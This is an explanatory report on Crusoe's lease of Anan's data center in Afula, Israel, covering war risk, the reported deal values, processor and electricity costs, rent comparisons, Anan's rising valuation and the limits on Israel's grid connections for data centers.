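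### War and physical risk

Crusoe signed the lease during the war with Iran, the month after the drone strike on Amazon's data center in the Gulf showed that data centers could be hit. Shahaf's article described missiles and drones as a serious security concern for the Israeli industry.

Places near Afula have come under attack in recent years. In September 2024, the Lebanese group Hezbollah fired missiles at the Ramat David air base, about a dozen kilometers away. In June 2025, an Iranian missile hit the Bazan oil refinery in Haifa, roughly 30 kilometers from Afula, killing three workers and badly damaging the power station that supplied the refinery. Neither attack was aimed at a data center, but Afula is in the same valley as military targets, and the refinery strike showed that one hit can shut down a large industrial site by knocking out its power.

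At Anan's Tsor'a project, where Europe Israel expects security customers, the company describes several levels of protection below ground. Anan's Afula building will stand mostly above ground. None of the published reports explains why Anan dropped the original underground plan, but building above ground is usually cheaper and faster, and commercial customers may not want to pay for the extra protection.

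If an attack cut the power line to Afula, generators could keep the computers running until the fuel ran out. Backup systems would help much less if a missile hit the building, because the spare equipment is on the same site as the equipment it would replace.

Leasing does little to protect Crusoe from a direct hit. Anan would lose the building, but Crusoe would lose its processors, which could be worth several times as much as the space they occupy. Replacements might take months to arrive, and customers might leave in the meantime. Crusoe could move some work to other countries if it had spare machines there, though this is easier for a finished model than for one still being trained on thousands of connected processors.

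Crusoe told Globes, in words that are probably Yariv's, that the relationship between the Israeli team and the American management "allows them to trust us to make the right choices". It also said it believed that the situation would improve and that it would expand in Israel. This explains how the company got comfortable with the decision, but Crusoe said little about physical protection and gave no information about insurance, shelters or backup sites.

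Crusoe has since acted in line with its statements by expanding in Afula and adding the two Mega DC sites. Having several sites reduces the chance that one strike would stop all its Israeli computing, although they all depend on the same national grid. Baxtel reported in November that Crusoe had also shown interest in renting capacity at a planned 400-megawatt campus in Salalah, Oman, so the war has not deterred it from the wider region either.

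## How much money does the lease involve?

Within days of the signing, the Israeli press had reported three different values for the Afula agreement: hundreds of millions of dollars, $1 billion and $3 billion. The lowest figure is consistent with the rent Anan would collect. The $3 billion is an estimate of everything Crusoe would spend at the site over ten years, mostly on processors. The Jerusalem Post put the size of the deal at $1 billion but didn't explain what that figure measured.

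### How the estimate reaches $3 billion

Globes cited estimates of three costs. Crusoe would pay at least $1.75 billion for 12,000 Nvidia processors, about $60 million a year in rent and about $70 million a year for electricity. Over ten years, that comes to slightly more than $3 billion:

$1.75 billion + 10 × ($60 million + $70 million) = $3.05 billion

| Cost | Over ten years | Share of total | Who receives the money |
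|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | $1.75 billion | 57% | Nvidia and other equipment suppliers |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | 23% | Power producers and the grid |
| Rent | $0.6 billion | 20% | Anan |

Only the rent goes to Anan, so the $3 billion is about five times what Crusoe would pay its landlord. Anan may also collect Crusoe's electricity payments and pass them on to a supplier, which would increase its revenue but add little profit. The $3 billion is easy to confuse with Anan's company valuation of NIS 3 billion, which is about a third as much money.

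The total leaves out staff, software, insurance, network connections and interest. If Crusoe borrowed the whole $1.75 billion at an illustrative rate of 8%, it would owe $140 million in interest in the first year, more than the rent and electricity together.

But the $3 billion total counts a payment due in ten years the same as one due today. Discounted at the same 8% a year, ten years of rent are worth about $400 million at the start of the lease, and the total falls to about $2.6 billion. The ten-year period is also an assumption. Over fifteen years, the same yearly costs would bring the undiscounted total to $3.7 billion.

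### What the smaller sums could measure

Globes estimates the rent at $60 million a year, which comes to $600 million over ten years, or nearly $690 million if the rent rises 3% a year. Both totals fit the "hundreds of millions" reported in The Jerusalem Post, but so would the total for any lease of between about four and sixteen years at $60 million a year.

The $1 billion could be several things:

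| Possible meaning | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anan's estimated value | Just over $1 billion |
| Rent for 40 megawatts over ten years | $0.6 billion |
| Rent and electricity for 40 megawatts over ten years | $1.3 billion |
| Rent for 80 megawatts over ten years | $1.2 billion |

The $1 billion figure best matches Anan's value. A journalist could easily have turned "a deal that values the company at $1 billion" into "a $1 billion deal". For the rent on 40 megawatts to total $1 billion, the lease would have to run almost seventeen years at a constant $60 million a year, or about fourteen with 3% yearly increases. That is possible, but a $1 billion rent fits less well with "hundreds of millions".

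### The price and power of the processors

Globes' estimate works out to about $146,000 per processor. Nvidia sells many of its newest processors in racks of 72 that work together as one machine. Crusoe's 12,000 processors would fill about 167 of these racks, at $10.5 million each.

That is a lot for one chip, but the sum probably covers much more than chips. Each group of processors needs ordinary computer chips (CPUs) to direct it, as well as memory, storage, network switches and a great deal of cable. Crusoe may also have to pay for installation, spare parts and the pipes that carry coolant through the racks.

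A larger Israeli order gives a rough check on the price. In November 2026, Globes reported that Nvidia would supply 200,000 processors to four companies in Israel, including Crusoe. It cited estimates of $25 billion to $30 billion for the deals, which would use 450 to 500 megawatts. The article also described the supply as more than 150,000 Blackwell and Rubin processors, Nvidia's two latest generations, plus tens of thousands of CPUs. The cost per GPU is $125,000 to $150,000 if all 200,000 processors are GPUs, but it could be as high as $200,000 if that total includes the CPUs.

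The Afula estimate falls within that range, but this is only mild support because both sets of figures come from Globes and may rest on the same assumptions. Afula looks cheap per megawatt, at $44 million compared with about $58 million for the middle of the November ranges. At $58 million per megawatt, equipment for 40 megawatts would cost $2.3 billion and the ten-year total would be about $3.6 billion, so Globes was right to write "at least" before the $1.75 billion.

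Globes' estimate of 12,000 processors is harder to reconcile with the lease's 40 megawatts. Bitdeer (2026), a Singapore company that mines bitcoin and builds AI data centers, has leased 21.7 megawatts of IT load in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It plans to install 128 of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems there, each with 72 Blackwell processors. That is 9,216 processors at about 2.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the other computer equipment. At that rate, Crusoe could fit about 17,000 processors into 40 megawatts of IT load, while Globes' estimate works out to 3.3 kilowatts each.

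There are two likely explanations. Crusoe may install a newer generation that uses more power per processor. According to Globes, it promised in June at least 45,000 Vera Rubin processors for its roughly 150 megawatts in Israel, which also works out to 3.3 kilowatts each. Or the 40 megawatts may be the site's total draw. With a PUE of 1.4, about 29 megawatts would reach the computers, leaving 2.4 kilowatts for each of 12,000 processors, the same as in Johor Bahru. The first explanation is simpler because Crusoe has named Vera Rubin for its Israeli sites.

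### The price of electricity

If the 40 megawatts are the data center's total draw, the $70 million a year implies a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 60 agorot (hundredths of a shekel) at NIS 3 to the dollar. If they are only the IT load, the price is 15.4 cents (46 agorot) with a PUE (the ratio of total power to IT power) of 1.3, or 12.5 cents (37 agorot) with a PUE of 1.6.

Israeli households paid roughly 54 agorot per kilowatt-hour before value-added tax in 2025. Large users who connect at high voltage normally pay less, because they don't use the local low-voltage network. Their price also varies by season and time of day, and a data center that runs around the clock uses a lot of electricity at night, when it is cheaper. Crusoe is unlikely to pay more than a household, so 60 agorot looks too high.

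The lower prices are more believable, which suggests that Globes' estimate includes power for cooling on top of the 40 megawatts. This evidence is weak, because the estimate may be based on a high tariff and processors rarely run at full power all year. If average use were 80%, the price of 46 agorot would rise to 58.

Crusoe may also be able to negotiate a lower electricity price. In November 2026, Globes reported that the solar company Doral would sell discounted electricity to the Fattal hotel chain for NIS 700 million over ten years. It also reported that another supplier, Meshek Energy, had signed a NIS 250 million contract with the construction group Ashtrom. Crusoe's estimated bill is about NIS 210 million a year, three times what Fattal will pay per year on average. A discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour would save Crusoe roughly $4 million a year.

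### How the rent compares

An outside estimate puts the Afula rent at $60 million a year for 40 megawatts, which is $1.5 million per megawatt, or $125 per kilowatt a month. The closest comparison is the space Crusoe later leased from Mega DC, also in Israel. Mega DC reports that it expects $85 million a year from 67.6 megawatts, which is $1.26 million per megawatt, or $105 per kilowatt a month. At that rate, Anan would collect about $50 million a year in Afula.

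Rents abroad are mostly higher. In Tydal, Norway, Bitdeer has leased 121 megawatts of IT load to Volta for $4.7 billion over 16 years. That averages $294 million a year, or $2.4 million per megawatt of IT load.

Hut 8 (2026), a US data center developer, signed a 15-year lease in May for 352 megawatts of IT load at its Beacon Point campus in Texas. The $9.8 billion contract averages $1.86 million per megawatt a year.

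On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 announced another lease, worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, with a developer of frontier AI models that it did not name. That lease covers about 200 megawatts of utility capacity, the power available from the grid, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). That averages $400 million a year, or about $2 million a year per megawatt.

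These contracts measure power differently, which can change the income per megawatt by 40%. In July, Hut 8 reported that its AI leases at the time totaled 949 megawatts of IT load, supported by 1,330 megawatts of utility capacity. Its expected yearly income of $1.75 billion is $1.84 million per megawatt of IT load, or $1.32 million per megawatt of utility capacity. The next table uses the ratio of utility capacity to IT load, 1.4, to estimate the missing figure for each Hut 8 lease. Afula's 40 megawatts could be either measure, so the table uses the same ratio to show both possibilities.

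| Lease | Years | Yearly rent per MW of IT load | Yearly rent per MW of grid supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afula, if the 40 MW are IT load | Not disclosed | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Afula, if the 40 MW are total draw | Not disclosed | $2.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Hut 8, May | 15 | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Hut 8, December | 18 | $2.8 million | $2.0 million |
| Bitdeer, Tydal | 16 | $2.4 million | $2.2 million |

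The rent suggests that the 40 megawatts are total draw, because it would be low by international standards for 40 megawatts of IT load but ordinary for that much total draw. The electricity bill, however, suggests they are IT load, because its price per kilowatt-hour makes more sense that way. Either estimate could be wrong by enough to explain the disagreement, and an Israeli landlord with no operating record might well accept a lower rent than Hut 8 does.

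Lease length affects the comparison because rents usually rise over time, so a long lease has a higher average. Base rent in Hut 8's December lease rises 3% a year. If the $7.2 billion is the sum of 18 such payments, the rent in the first year is:

$7.2 billion × 0.03 ÷ (1.03¹⁸ − 1) ≈ $308 million

That is $1.54 million per megawatt of grid supply, well below the 18-year average of $2 million. It is almost the same as Afula's $1.5 million if Afula's 40 megawatts are total draw. The average over the first ten years would be $1.76 million. Globes did not say whether its $60 million was the first year's rent or an average, so yearly increases may explain part of the apparent gap between Afula and the American lease.

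The contracts also differ in what the payments cover. Hut 8's leases are "triple-net", so the tenant pays operating costs, taxes and insurance on top of the rent, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase*. The Tydal contract covers services as well as space. Anan will operate the Afula site, and if the $60 million must cover its technicians and maintenance, Anan will keep less of each dollar than Hut 8 does.

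The building standard also affects the rent. The Afula design has two full sets of electrical equipment, which cost more than one set with a few spares. Some AI tenants would accept less backup for a lower rent, particularly for training, where software can save its progress and resume after a failure. Norway's climate gives Bitdeer a different advantage. Its 121 megawatts of IT load need only 133 megawatts of supply, a ratio of 1.1, so very little of the power goes to cooling.

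Tenants also pay more for space they can use sooner. Hut 8's December lease brings in about 50% more per megawatt of grid supply than the average of its earlier AI leases. The site already has live grid power, and Hut 8 aims to finish the data center by the second quarter of 2027. An early opening at Afula would justify a higher rent than Mega DC will charge for space it delivers in 2027 and 2028, but Anan has not published an opening date.

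### Processors that age faster than the lease

Globes' $3 billion figure includes only one purchase of processors over the decade. AI cloud companies commonly spread the cost of processors over five or six years, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. If Crusoe replaced all its processors once at the same price, its ten-year spending would be $4.8 billion, almost three quarters of it on processors.

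How much Crusoe must charge depends heavily on how long the processors stay useful. Based on Globes' estimates, each processor's share of the rent and electricity is about $10,800 a year. The table adds the purchase price, spread evenly over different lifetimes, and gives the cost of each hour Crusoe could sell. It leaves out interest, staff and profit.

| Years in use | Cost per hour if always rented | Cost per hour if rented 80% of the time |
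|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5.40 | $6.75 |
| 6 | $4.01 | $5.01 |
| 10 | $2.90 | $3.63 |

Once Crusoe has recovered a processor's purchase price, running it costs only about $1.24 an hour in rent and electricity. Crusoe can then charge much less for it than when it was new and still make money, but the processor takes up power that a newer model could use. Crusoe has only 40 megawatts in its first lease, so it may want to replace working processors once new ones earn enough extra to pay for themselves.

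Recent prices suggest that older processors keep their value longer than many people feared. EconoTimes reported that renting an Nvidia H100, released in 2022, cost $3.10 an hour on November 24, 2026, up about 41%. Prices for the A100, which is two years older, had also risen. EconoTimes linked the increases to strong demand and limited data center capacity in the United States. Prices could fall if developers finish enough new data centers, and older processors would then lose value quickly.

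Crusoe carries most of this risk. It owns the processors, and unless its contract lets it leave early, it has to keep paying rent after they become outdated. Newer processors may also need more power per rack or different cooling. The lease presumably specifies whether Anan or Crusoe would pay to refit the building, but neither company has disclosed those terms.

Crusoe could pass some of the risk to customers by signing them to multiyear contracts, though these are often shorter than the lease. At Tydal, Volta has promised Bitdeer 16 years of payments. Volta's customer Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing over six years, partly from that site, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. If both contracts started together, Volta would still owe Bitdeer about $2.9 billion after Anthropic's ended, and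 would have to find new customers, probably after buying new processors.

Like Crusoe in Afula, Bitdeer is a tenant in Johor Bahru, where it signed a ten-year lease for a building it plans to fill with a single generation of processors. A company that wants space in a good location may have little choice but to sign a long lease, since the developer needs many years of rent to pay for the building.

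Anan's main risk is that Crusoe stops paying. Some landlords have protection against this. Google, for example, has guaranteed payments during the initial term of a 15-year lease at Hut 8's River Bend site. No published report mentions a similar guarantee at Afula. If Crusoe failed, Anan would still have the building and its grid connection, but it would need a new tenant to replace about $60 million a year in rent.

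## Why did the lease raise Anan's value to about NIS 3 billion?

In April 2026, Crusoe agreed to rent space from Anan. It did not buy any part of the company, and neither company announced a sale of shares. The NIS 3 billion is an estimate of Anan's value once it had a tenant. No investor had paid that price when Globes and The Jerusalem Post published the figure, and neither newspaper said who had made the estimate.

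A lease sets only a rent, so estimating the landlord's value from it takes several assumptions. An investment gives a value more directly: if an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a company, the price implies that the whole company is worth $100 million. For the Afula lease, the assumptions can lead to a value close to NIS 3 billion for Anan, but only if Anan builds cheaply and its other projects are also worth a lot.

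### The owners

PAI, Europe Israel and Lian Group set up Anan. PAI is the family company of the singer Omer Adam, who controls it with his father Yaniv, according to TechRound. The brothers Maor and Snir Melul head Europe Israel, a property company. Nessim-Sariel Gaon and Fiorenzo Manganiello founded Lian Group, an investment firm. In October 2024, Globes reported that Adam and the Meluls together were thought to hold more than half of Anan's shares, and Lian more than 40%.

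Adam and Maor Melul are close friends who had bought income-producing property together for more than a decade, including a shopping mall in Afula. They met Gaon in Dubai in 2020, when he was looking for somewhere to spend the Sabbath. Gaon knew the data center business through Polar, which later led Crusoe to Anan.

The owners' first plan, in 2021, was to invest NIS 400 million, then about $122.5 million, in an underground data center at Afula (Hazani, 2021, *Singer Omer Adam Partnering With Europe-Israel Group and Swiss Fund Lian Group*). The current estimate for a 100-megawatt data center above ground is $850 million, about seven times as much.

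### How the valuations rose

The table converts each valuation at roughly the exchange rate on its date. The last two reports gave valuations in dollars, which the table converts at NIS 3 to the dollar.

| Date | Shekels | Dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 550–600 million | 145–160 million | Press estimate, when Anan borrowed for Tsor'a |
| November 2025 | 1 billion | 305 million | Agreed sale of a 20% stake |
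| April 2026 | about 3 billion | about 1 billion | Press estimate, after the Crusoe lease |
| June 2026 | about 4.8 billion | 1.6 billion | Press report on the Leumi Partners investment |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 billion | 1.2 billion | Press report |

The 2024 estimate is weak because it is about the same as the NIS 550 million that Tsor'a was then expected to cost. Tsor'a was only half planned and a bank was paying for most of it, so it did not make its owners' shares worth the building's full cost.

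The November 2025 figure is better because it comes from a negotiated price. Battery Global Advisors (BGA), a Boston investment manager with about $4 billion in assets, agreed to buy 20% of Anan. The deal valued the whole company at NIS 1 billion, according to Globes and The Jerusalem Post, which cited Globes. At that valuation, the 20% stake is worth NIS 200 million, or about $61 million.

Data Center Map is wrong to say that BGA bought its 20% "for $306m". That figure is Anan's entire valuation of NIS 1 billion, converted at NIS 3.27 to the dollar. If BGA had paid $306 million for 20%, Anan would already have been worth $1.5 billion five months before it had Crusoe as a tenant.

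BGA may have agreed to pay a little more than $61 million. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the deal would give Anan new capital, so at least some of the money was to go to the company rather than its owners. If Anan was worth NIS 1 billion before that investment, BGA would have to invest NIS 250 million to own a fifth of the company, which would then be worth NIS 1.25 billion. It is also unclear whether BGA completed the purchase. Reports on the Crusoe lease named only the founders as owners.

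The valuation tripled in shekels from November to April, and rose slightly more in dollars because the shekel had strengthened. The conversions in Bank Leumi's *Press Release* list imply a rate of about NIS 3.3 to the dollar in November 2025, and the bank used about NIS 3.1 in May 2026.

The next investor was Leumi Partners, a wholly owned subsidiary of Bank Leumi that buys stakes in companies, according to the bank's *Leumi Partners*. On June 23, Gilad (2026) reported in the Globes article *שווי חברת השרתים של עומר אדם ומאור מלול קופץ ל-1.6 מיליארד ד'* ("Value of Omer Adam and Maor Melul's server company jumps to $1.6 billion") that Leumi Partners had signed its investment agreement in the previous few days. The article said that Anan's value had "jumped" to $1.6 billion by the time of the signing, so Leumi Partners may have agreed on a lower valuation earlier.

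Gilad also wrote that $1.6 billion was four times Anan's value at the start of the year, which implies a value of $400 million. That is more than the $305 million in the BGA deal but close to NIS 1.25 billion at the exchange rate of early 2026, so Gilad may have started from Anan's value with BGA's money included.

In November, Globes put Anan at $1.2 billion, a quarter less than in June. Anan's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the two figures could come from people with different views of the company. Investors' enthusiasm may also have cooled. The market value of Mega Or, Mega DC's parent, fell from about NIS 24 billion in early June, according to Ynetnews, to NIS 21 billion in July, according to Globes' *Israeli institutions invest $1b in data centers co EdgeConneX*.

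### Why lenders want a tenant

A data center without a tenant has costs but no income, so a bank that finances one takes the risk that the developer won't find a customer in time to repay the loan. Once a tenant signs a lease, the bank can compare the rent with the loan payments.

If a bank wanted the annual rent to be 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, Crusoe's estimated rent of $60 million a year would support payments of about $46 million. At 7% interest, those payments would repay a loan of about $420 million over fifteen years, or about $324 million over ten. Building forty megawatts at Afula would cost an estimated $340 million, so even a ten-year lease could support a loan for nearly the whole building, though a bank would normally require the owners to put in some of their own money.

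The lease's value also depends on the tenant's finances. Meitav, one of the Israeli institutions that invested in the US data center company EdgeConneX, told Globes that contracts with the largest companies gave it the confidence to invest. Crusoe is a fast-growing private company that has to keep raising money, so a bank would probably lend less against its rent than against the same rent from Microsoft or Google.

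Anan got its first large loan in October 2024, when the Israeli bank Mizrahi Tefahot agreed to lend it NIS 410 million (about $109 million) for Tsor'a. The bank didn't require a main customer or personal guarantees, which are promises by the owners to repay the loan themselves if the company can't. According to Globes, Israeli banks customarily ask data center developers for both. Those terms had driven other real estate companies out of the field.

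The bank was taking a risk. At 6% interest, for example, the loan would cost about NIS 25 million a year, with no rent coming in to pay it. Adam and the Meluls owned income-producing property that Globes valued at more than NIS 1.5 billion, but without guarantees the bank would normally have no claim on it if Anan failed.

Still, Mizrahi Tefahot had reason to make the loan. Anan had a building permit and an agreement for electricity, and its owners were to contribute NIS 150 million, about 27% of the planned cost. Several banks are thought to have competed for the deal, including Bank Leumi, whose investment arm bought into Anan less than two years later. Mizrahi Tefahot also had experience with data centers, having taken part in refinancing $400 million of loans to Compass, which operates Amazon's data centers in Israel.

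A year later, Globes reported a higher total cost of more than NIS 1 billion, with NIS 420 million coming from the loan and NIS 200 million from the owners. Anan therefore still needed at least NIS 380 million, and BGA's money would have covered a little over half of that. The budget may have grown because the first one covered only the initial 16 megawatts and the second covered all 32. If so, the cost per megawatt barely changed, from about $9.1 million in 2024 to $9.5 million in 2025.

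### From rent to value

Property investors often value a building by dividing its yearly net income by a capitalization rate, the return they want on the purchase price. They accept a lower rate, which raises the building's value, when they trust the tenant and expect the rent to last.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a valuation by Anan or any investor. It treats the whole estimated rent of $60 million as net income and uses a rate of 7%:

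$60 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $857 million

Anan first has to put up the building. Globes' estimate for Afula works out to $8.5 million per megawatt, or $340 million for 40 megawatts, which leaves:

$857 million − $340 million = $517 million

On these assumptions, the lease would be worth about $517 million to Anan beyond the cost of construction. Anan's estimated value rose by about $695 million between November and April, so the lease could account for roughly three quarters of the increase.

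The result depends heavily on the capitalization rate and the building cost. The next table shows how many millions of dollars remain for Anan after it pays to build the 40 megawatts.

| Capitalization rate | Value of the rent | Left at $8.5 million per MW | Left at $10 million per MW | Left at $12 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,000 | 660 | 600 | 520 |
| 7% | 857 | 517 | 457 | 377 |
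| 8% | 750 | 410 | 350 | 270 |
| 9% | 667 | 327 | 267 | 187 |

Three of the example's simplifications make Anan look more valuable than it probably is. One is that the example treats all the rent as net income, even though Anan will operate the site. If operating it cost Anan $6 million a year that it could not charge to Crusoe, the estimated value would fall by about $86 million.

The rent also doesn't start until Anan delivers the space. If that takes two years and investors require a 10% annual return, the $857 million is worth $708 million today, and the amount left after construction costs drops to $368 million.

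Dividing by 7% also assumes that the income never ends. Ten years of Crusoe's rent, discounted at the same 7%, is worth about $421 million, so half of the $857 million would have to come from what Anan earns after a ten-year lease ends, or a little over a third if the lease runs fifteen years. Anan might then find a new tenant at a good rent, since buildings with a large grid connection are scarce, or it might have to refit the aging data center first.

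Ofer Yanai, who controls the energy company Nofar Energy and is planning a data center in Shoham, is more optimistic. According to Ynetnews, he said that a developer could build and sell a 50-megawatt site within three years for a profit of $850 million. That is $17 million per megawatt, compared with about $13 million in the example. Yanai had just announced that he was buying the Shoham land for NIS 361 million, so he had a reason to sound confident.

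### Is $8.5 million per megawatt realistic?

Afula looks cheap compared with the sites Mega DC has leased to Crusoe. Mega DC expects to spend $700 million on 57.6 megawatts near Rahat and $90 million on 10 megawatts in Haifa, according to Globes. Estimates for other Israeli projects vary widely.

| Project | Estimated cost | Capacity | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anan, Afula | $850 million | 100 MW | $8.5 million |
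| NED, Netanya | NIS 1.3 billion (about $430 million) | 50 MW | $8.7 million |
| Mega DC, Haifa | $90 million | 10 MW | $9.0 million |
| Anan, Tsor'a | More than NIS 1 billion (about $305 million) | 32 MW | At least $9.5 million |
| Two Nebius sites | $880 million | 80 MW | $11.0 million |
| Ashdod, first estimate | $1.5 billion | 130 MW | $11.5 million |
| Mega DC, near Rahat | $700 million | 57.6 MW | $12.2 million |
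| Ashdod, August 2026 | $4.5 billion | Up to 250 MW | At least $18 million |

NED's site is the best support for the Afula estimate because it costs only $8.7 million per megawatt, even though being underground and having liquid cooling both add to its cost.

The Ashdod project is a reason to treat early budgets with caution. Israel Desks' *Serverfarm, Israel Infrastructure Fund to build Israel's largest data center in Ashdod* estimated its cost at about $1.5 billion. By August, the estimate had tripled while the planned capacity had less than doubled, according to Gilad (2026), in *בהשקעה של 4.5 מיליארד ד': דליה מגדילה את חלקה בחוות השרתים* ("With a $4.5 billion investment, Dalia increases its share of the server farm"). The later figure includes a substation, which may explain some of the difference. Servers and processors could add as much as $7 billion.

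Part of the gap between Afula and Mega DC could also come from how the companies count megawatts. If Afula's 100 megawatts are total power draw and Mega DC's are IT load, then with a PUE of 1.4 Afula would cost $11.9 million per megawatt of IT load, almost the same as the site near Rahat.

The gap matters because the Afula estimates combine a low building cost with a high rent. They imply that Anan would earn 17.6% of its construction cost in rent each year, while Mega DC expects yearly revenue of 10.8% of its cost. If the 40 megawatts at Afula had Mega DC's average cost and revenue per megawatt, the calculation at 7% would be:

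$718 million − $467 million = $251 million

That is less than half of the $517 million in the original example. Land is too small a part of the cost to explain so large a difference, even though Anan bought its land early and cheaply. The Afula estimates are probably somewhat too favorable to Anan.

### What the rest of the value could be

Even the more favorable result, $517 million, is about $483 million short of Anan's estimated value of $1 billion. Tsor'a could account for some of the difference. If Anan leased all 32 megawatts there at the Afula rent, the same method would give $686 million, or about $380 million after construction costs. But if the tenant paid only for the computers' share of the power, as in the plan for the first stage, it would rent 20 megawatts, and only about $125 million would remain after construction costs. Tsor'a also had no tenant when the bank lent the money,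 and Anan owes that loan whether or not it finds one.

The unleased part of Afula was probably worth more. At $13 million per megawatt, the other 60 megawatts would add about $775 million if Anan leased them on the same terms. An investor who saw a one-in-three chance of that would have paid about $258 million for the possibility in April. Crusoe's option to expand made such a lease more likely.

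Crusoe had leased another 40 megawatts by late June. On the example's assumptions, that lease would also be worth $517 million. Adding it to April's $1 billion gives about $1.5 billion, close to the June valuation of $1.6 billion. But the April figure presumably already included some of the value of a possible second lease, so the match is less close than it appears.

Mega Or expected total revenue of more than NIS 1 billion a year, according to Ynetnews, so its market value in July was at most 21 times its expected annual revenue. Anan's $1 billion valuation was about 17 times the estimated annual rent from its first lease. Anan's valuation was therefore not extravagant by the standards of the Israeli market in 2026, though the comparison is rough because Mega Or also had Nvidia and Nebius as customers and owned other income-producing property.

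The planned sites are the hardest part to value. In October 2024, the consulting firm 11Stream estimated that Anan could reach 130 megawatts by 2030, all of it at Tsor'a and Afula. By April 2026, Anan expected its projects to total more than 500 megawatts, helped by what The Jerusalem Post called binding agreements with unnamed foreign AI investors and companies. In June, Ynetnews reported a plan for only about 200 megawatts.

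Until a planned site has a grid connection, it is worth little more than its land. In October 2026 the Electricity Authority, Israel's electricity regulator, limited each new data center to 200 megawatts and all data center connections to a total of 1,300 megawatts, Globes reported. Anan's 500 megawatts would be 38% of that total, and it has to compete for that capacity with Mega DC and every other developer in the country.

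## Can Israel's electricity grid supply the site and its expansion?

Israel's power plants could easily supply the Afula site on most days. Even at the planned 100 megawatts, it would add only about 1% to the country's average consumption. It is unclear whether the site has permission to draw that much. In July 2026, the Electricity Authority halted new requests to connect large data centers because developers had asked for far more power than the country could provide. The halt was still in force in early December. Anan probably had approval for at least part of the Afula site before July, but the reports on Afula and on the halt don't give an amount.

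### How a data center gets its connection

The Electricity Authority sets the rules. Noga, a company wholly owned by the government, manages the electricity system under a license from the Authority and examines whether the system can carry a large new load. The Israel Electric Corporation builds the connection.

A developer first sends Noga a plan stating how many megawatts it wants. Noga studies the request and sends back its findings. Tenants generally want to see an explicit connection permit from the Israel Electric Corporation before they sign a lease, according to Globes' *Regulator makes future of server farms in Israel uncertain*.

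The physical work comes next, and even a data center of 30 to 50 megawatts may need its own substation to lower the voltage of power from the transmission line. Building one takes three to five years, compared with two to four for the data center itself, according to Israelinfo's *Израиль хочет стать державой искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("Israel wants to become an AI power"). A site's existing substation may also be too small. The one at the former tire factory in Hadera can supply only 40 megawatts, Globes reported, and Mega DC wants about 1,100 there.

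A developer can't avoid the grid by building a private power plant next door, because Israeli law requires the plant and the data center to connect to the national grid separately, according to Globes' *Dalia Energy ups stake in Ashdod data center to 50%*. The Authority wants to keep this rule so that one customer can't take generating capacity intended for the whole population.

Israel also can't import electricity during a shortage, because its grid isn't connected to its neighbors' grids. The country has 18,800 megawatts of generating capacity, and demand peaked at 17,300 megawatts in August 2025, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Управление электроэнергии ограничит мощность новых дата-центров 200 Мв* (2026) ("Electricity Authority will limit new data centers to 200 MW"). That left 1,500 megawatts to spare, assuming every plant was working.

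Very large data centers can also destabilize the grid if they disconnect suddenly. Generation and consumption have to match from second to second, and the frequency of the current rises when a big consumer drops out. If the frequency moves too far, other equipment shuts down to prevent damage, and the failure can spread. A small, isolated grid is less able to absorb such a shock than a continental one.

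### Why the requests piled up

Until 2026, developers could apply for free. Noga handled requests in the order they arrived and didn't require developers to show that they had money, customers or experience in building data centers, according to Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026). A developer with several possible sites therefore had good reason to apply early for all of them. Industry sources familiar with Mega Or and SDS told the newspaper that the two companies filed so many requests partly because they expected Noga to approve only a few.

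In June, the Authority proposed rules to shorten the queue by charging developers to keep their places in it. Requests over the previous two years had passed 8,000 megawatts. Developers would pay about NIS 1 million a year for a 50-megawatt project and about another million for each additional 50 megawatts, NEWSru.co.il reported. They would also have to show financing plans and permits. Data centers in outlying regions would get priority, and the Authority could reject a project that would have to wait more than seven years for power.

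The Authority calculated that this would eliminate most requests. The fee alone seems too small to do that. At the cost per megawatt that Globes reported for Afula, a 50-megawatt data center costs about NIS 1.3 billion to build, and the yearly fee would be less than 0.1% of that. The demand for a real financing plan would probably have stopped more speculators.

In the short term the draft made the queue much longer, because developers rushed to file before the rules took effect. Within six weeks they requested another 19,000 megawatts, bringing the total to 27,000. The draft came out only about five weeks before the halt, so some of the rush may have started earlier, when the industry was expecting new rules.

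The requests total three times Israel's average consumption of about 9,000 megawatts. Israelinfo reports the total in megavolt-amperes, which would make it about 25,700 megawatts. The difference hardly matters, since many of the requested projects were never likely to be built.

### The halt of July 20

On July 20, the Authority told Noga to stop processing new requests for 140 days. Azulai (2026) reported in Ynet that Noga had warned in the preceding weeks that approving more would endanger the system's stability. Without the halt, Noga would have had to refuse requests for more than 25,000 megawatts. The Authority planned to use the time to study how data centers affect the reliability of supply, electricity prices, competition and natural gas reserves. The halt applies to data centers of 8 megawatts or more, according to CTech's *From Ashalim to Hadera*, so it covers anything Anan might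 want to add in Afula.

By then Noga had committed about 1,500 megawatts to data centers. If developers use all of it, data centers will consume 10% of Israel's electricity at the start of the 2030s, the Authority said in Globes' *Electricity Authority halts server farm permits* (2026).

Uzi Zrahia, Noga's vice president for planning and development, told Globes that the company had expected to connect 1,000 megawatts but managed to approve more than 1,500. "We used up the capacity of the system until 2035," he said. The Authority said the approved amount was three to four times what the government's Nagel committee had recommended, which implies a recommendation of roughly 375 to 500 megawatts.

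Noga has promised the 1,500 megawatts in Zrahia's statement to data centers that are mostly unfinished, so the grid isn't carrying that full load yet. Some of the projects may never open. If developers abandon a third of that capacity, 500 megawatts would become available without a new power plant. This is why the Authority also asked Noga to check whether the existing commitments were feasible.

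In August, a document from Noga showed that it had examined 22 of 100 projects and returned its findings, while 78 were still in preparation, according to Ynetnews' *AI boom drives 100 data center bids across Israel*. The sites included an IKEA property in Beersheba and shopping center properties in Tiberias and Kiryat Shmona. Each of these three requests was for 500 megawatts, five times as much power as the whole Afula plan would use.

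### The rules proposed since September

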